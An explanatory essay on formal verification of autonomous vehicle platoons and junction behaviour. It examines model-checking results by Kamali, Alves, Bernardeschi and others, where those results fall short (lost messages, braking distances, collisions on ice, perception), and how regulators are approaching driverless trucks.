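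The test used real sensors, motors and a real communication link, which AJPF and UPPAAL can only model. But the test was narrow. The newcomer was the last of the three rovers, so it apparently joined from the rear, where no gap has to open. If so, the test did not exercise the coordination with vehicle X. It also left out the driver, who makes the lane change on a motorway. One successful join is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed one attempt in three would still pass a single test two times out of three.

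Road tests would be more realistic, but they take a very long time to show that accidents are rare. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To show this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a developer would need about three million hours without an accident, or more than 340 years of continuous driving by one car. Many cars could share the driving, but all would be unverified cars on public roads. This is a strong reason to prove properties of at least some parts of the system. When the journal article on the platoon appeared, the team was still moving its software to a real vehicle.

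### Controllers and collisions

None of the twelve printed properties states that vehicles never collide. The vehicles in the UPPAAL model have no positions or speeds, and the model represents the space in front of vehicle X as a yes-or-no flag that becomes true when X reports to the leader. If X's controller reported too early, the property about making room would still hold in the model even though the real gap was too small.

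Kamali and colleagues reply that keeping a distance and following a path are standard problems in control engineering, with well-established mathematical methods. They rely on an analysis of this kind for their own controllers. One of the works they cite concerns string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes down the line. Without it, light braking by the leader could lead to harder and harder braking further back, and eventually to a collision. Checking the agents would not reveal this fault, because every agent could be making the right decisions.

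The division of labour is reasonable because model checkers are poorly suited to continuous motion. But the analysis of the controllers also depends on assumptions, mainly that the simulated physics represents real vehicles well enough. Kamali and colleagues say the match need not be exact because the controllers tolerate some differences.

Several earlier studies had addressed the control side of the problem. One from 1997 gave conditions on the controllers under which two merging platoons never collide above a given relative speed. Kamali and colleagues say such studies leave out the coordination that their own work verifies. A full safety argument would need both kinds of result for the same vehicles.

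### When messages are late or lost

Kamali and colleagues guarantee the joining and leaving procedures only while communication is reliable. They say that if communication fails, the platoon dissolves, which stops any joining or leaving. This rule is sensible, but the program they verified has no procedure for dissolving a platoon or for keeping it safe during a shorter delay from which it can recover. Adding these two procedures increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

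The proof therefore depends on an unverified fallback, and dissolving a platoon safely is difficult. Suppose the vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h with 5-metre gaps when the link fails, and the leader brakes at 5 m/s². If the first follower keeps its speed for *t* seconds, the gap shrinks by ½ × 5 × *t*² metres, so the follower hits the leader after about 1.4 seconds. The follower's own sensors might trigger its brakes in time, but the person inside probably could not brake that quickly.

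UPPAAL can represent lost messages and time limits, and since its checks took less than three seconds, it could probably handle a larger model. However, the team derives the simplified agent for UPPAAL from the graph that AJPF builds, so AJPF would have to explore the larger program first. Kamali and colleagues were investigating a way to simplify the agent's goals, beliefs and intentions before checking. This could make the program small enough for AJPF to check, but the team would then have to show that results about the simplified version also hold for the real code.

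### Reserving space on the road

The original study also assumed that cars change lane safely. In 2018, Kamali and colleagues, now including Sven Linker, added a spatial controller that checks whether there is room. It distinguishes reservations from claims. A reservation is the space a vehicle needs to operate safely, which is its own length plus its emergency stopping distance. A claim marks space the vehicle seeks to move into, much like a turn signal.

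When the agent orders a lane change, the spatial controller claims space in the new lane. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits for a limited time and aborts the manoeuvre if the overlap remains. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, and the car holds space in both lanes until it has moved across. A lane change could fail at random in the 2017 model, but here it fails because something is in the way.

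The team did not run AJPF again. The new controller allows the same sequences of interactions with the agent as the old model did, so the earlier results should carry over. This is an advantage of the modular approach, since a designer can replace one component without verifying everything again. But the agent program must stay the same, and the paper describes it as unchanged in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. Even a minor change would be a good reason to run AJPF again.

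To rule out collisions, Kamali and colleagues relied on a proof that Linker had already carried out in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people construct mathematical proofs and the computer checks each step. The proof treats any overlap between two reservations as a collision. For a vehicle *e*, the safety property is:

□¬∃*c* (*c* ≠ *e* ∧ ⟨re(*e*) ∧ re(*c*)⟩)

Here re(*e*) stands for the space that *e* reserves, and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". The formula means that no other vehicle *c* ever reserves any of the same space.

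The proof has two main assumptions: that every vehicle keeps its distance from the vehicles in front and behind, and that no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps space that a platoon member has claimed or reserved. The spatial controller makes the platoon's own vehicles obey the second, but it doesn't control other road users, and a driver who swerves across without looking would break that assumption.

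The assumption about distance is also hard to apply to a platoon. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop. If every reservation includes this distance, vehicles 5 metres apart always have overlapping reservations, so a normal platoon counts as a constant collision. The proof seems to need a shorter distance that allows for the vehicle in front also taking time to stop. Kamali and colleagues mention shorter relative braking distances as an advantage of platooning, but they do not explain how the reservations would account for them. A shorter distance is also safe only if each follower learns quickly that the vehicle ahead is braking, so safety may again depend on reliable messages.

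### Estimating the probability of a collision

Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, put the vehicles' motion into UPPAAL itself. They used a version of the tool in which clocks can run at varying rates, so that a clock can represent a position or a speed. Each follower calculates a target acceleration and a target speed from the vehicle in front:

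*a*ₜ = *a*ᶠ + *k*₁(*v*ᶠ − *v*)

*v*ₜ = *v*ᶠ + *k*₂(*x*ᶠ − *x* − *d*)

Here *x*, *v* and *a* are position, speed and acceleration, ᶠ marks the vehicle in front, *d* is the desired distance, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how strongly the follower reacts. A follower that is too far behind therefore has a higher target speed than the speed of the vehicle ahead. The model converts these targets into engine torque and includes wheel slip on different road surfaces.

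Statistical model checking simulates many random runs, rather than exploring every possible one, and estimates how likely a property is to hold. Bernardeschi and colleagues simulated a leader and three followers for 300 seconds, with the first follower leaving after 60 seconds. On dry asphalt with a desired distance of 15 metres, none of 138 runs had a collision. On ice, with the same distance and a lower torque limit, only 459 of 1,271 runs (about 36%) were free of collisions.

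In one of the crashes on ice, the remaining vehicles sped up to close the gap after a follower left. The vehicle in front then slowed down, and the last one ran into it. The properties the Liverpool and Sheffield team verified for leaving a platoon do not rule out a crash like this, because they do not cover grip.

Even on dry asphalt, where none of the 138 runs had a collision, the results support only a probability of at least 97% that a five-minute run is collision-free. That allows one collision in about three hours of driving. Bernardeschi and colleagues would need about 36 million collision-free runs to show that the platoon meets the target of one accident per million hours. The leader's target deceleration in their model never exceeds 0.25 m/s², so the results do not cover emergency stops. The model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and it removes a departing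 vehicle from the platoon without checking its lane change. It contains no agent program, so the estimates do not cover the code that makes the decisions.

### From platoons to ordinary roads

A platoon suits the agent-checking method unusually well, because most of its decisions depend on a few messages and distances. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) tried the same two checkers on rules for human drivers, using rules 170 to 172 of the UK Highway Code, which cover entering a road junction. Drivers must stop at a stop sign, give way to traffic on the main road and to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap.

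Alves and colleagues translated the rules into temporal logic, modelled a car and a junction as timed automata, and wrote a Gwendolen agent that follows the rules. UPPAAL verified 18 properties of the automata and AJPF verified 12 of the agent. They used the two checkers separately, without a theorem to combine the results.

Translating Highway Code rules into logic can introduce subtle errors. In their formula for rule 171, a car at a stop sign has to stop until there is a safe gap. In standard temporal logic, "p until q" is true if q is true at the start. A car that arrives when the junction is clear could therefore drive through without violating the formula, although the Highway Code says it must stop. The agent may well stop anyway, but checking it against this formula would not reveal a failure to do so.

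The study also leaves out most of driving. It models one agent on a nine-by-nine grid, with no steering, speed control or collision avoidance. The agent receives "safe gap" as a yes-or-no fact, whereas on a real road much of the difficulty is judging whether a gap is safe.

Many developers use machine learning to build a statistical model that connects a vehicle's inputs directly to its outputs. Dennis argues that it is still worth keeping the high-level decisions in a separate agent, like the platoon's. A checker can explore all of that agent's possible choices because the agent works with yes-or-no facts.

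The other components then need verification too, each with a suitable method. Dennis describes how this could work for a search-and-rescue rover. Each component has a contract, which states what it guarantees if its assumptions hold. One agent requests a recharge when the battery is low, another makes the charging point the destination, and the route planner guarantees that every route it suggests includes the destination. The team used such contracts to derive a result about whether the whole rover plans to recharge in time. However, one contract was only partly supported, because it covers all positions and AJPF checked the agent that chooses destinations only for particular ones.

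The main objection is that the proof doesn't cover perception or learned driving. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, the agent will act as though the road were empty, even if its decision-making is correct. A car that learns to steer directly from camera images has no separate decisions to check. Dennis points to tools that other researchers are developing for image classifiers, controllers and planners, and says all the components need verification before anyone can combine the results.

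Leahy and colleagues, who include Dennis and Fisher, describe verifying systems that contain opaque AI as an unsolved problem. The AI components can be very large, they may change over time, and assumptions about the data they will receive are likely to be wrong. Combining verification results is also difficult, even for a rule as simple as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The car has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out the stop, and each step needs a different kind of specification. Leahy and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns", events that designers cannot include in a model because they have not thought of them. The platoon team found a small example in simulation, when a lane change failed.

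The value of a verified decision-maker therefore depends on how often vehicles make bad decisions based on good information. Such decisions could cause a considerable share of failures in a platoon, because several vehicles have to follow the steps of a protocol in the right order. The share is probably smaller in city traffic, where the main difficulty is recognising what is happening. Dennis's argument also does not show that a car with a separate decision-maker would drive as well as one that learns all parts of driving together.

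Regulators will have to decide how much of this evidence to require. Lockridge (2026) reported in September, in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, that the US Department of Transportation has outlined plans for driverless-truck regulations and federal safety standards. It is not yet clear whether these rules will require formal proof of any component. Meanwhile, companies are preparing safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a particular system is safe. Kodiak AI says its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks is 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A safety case can include formal proofs, but it can also rest on tests and simulations.

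Some automated trucks are already carrying freight. Kodiak is hauling produce in California under the state's new testing rules, still with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that two Einride trucks without cabs are moving goods between a logistics company's facilities. The platoon in the Liverpool and Sheffield study relies on people in the following vehicles to change lane and to take over when their vehicle leaves the platoon, and a truck without a cab has nobody on board to do either.
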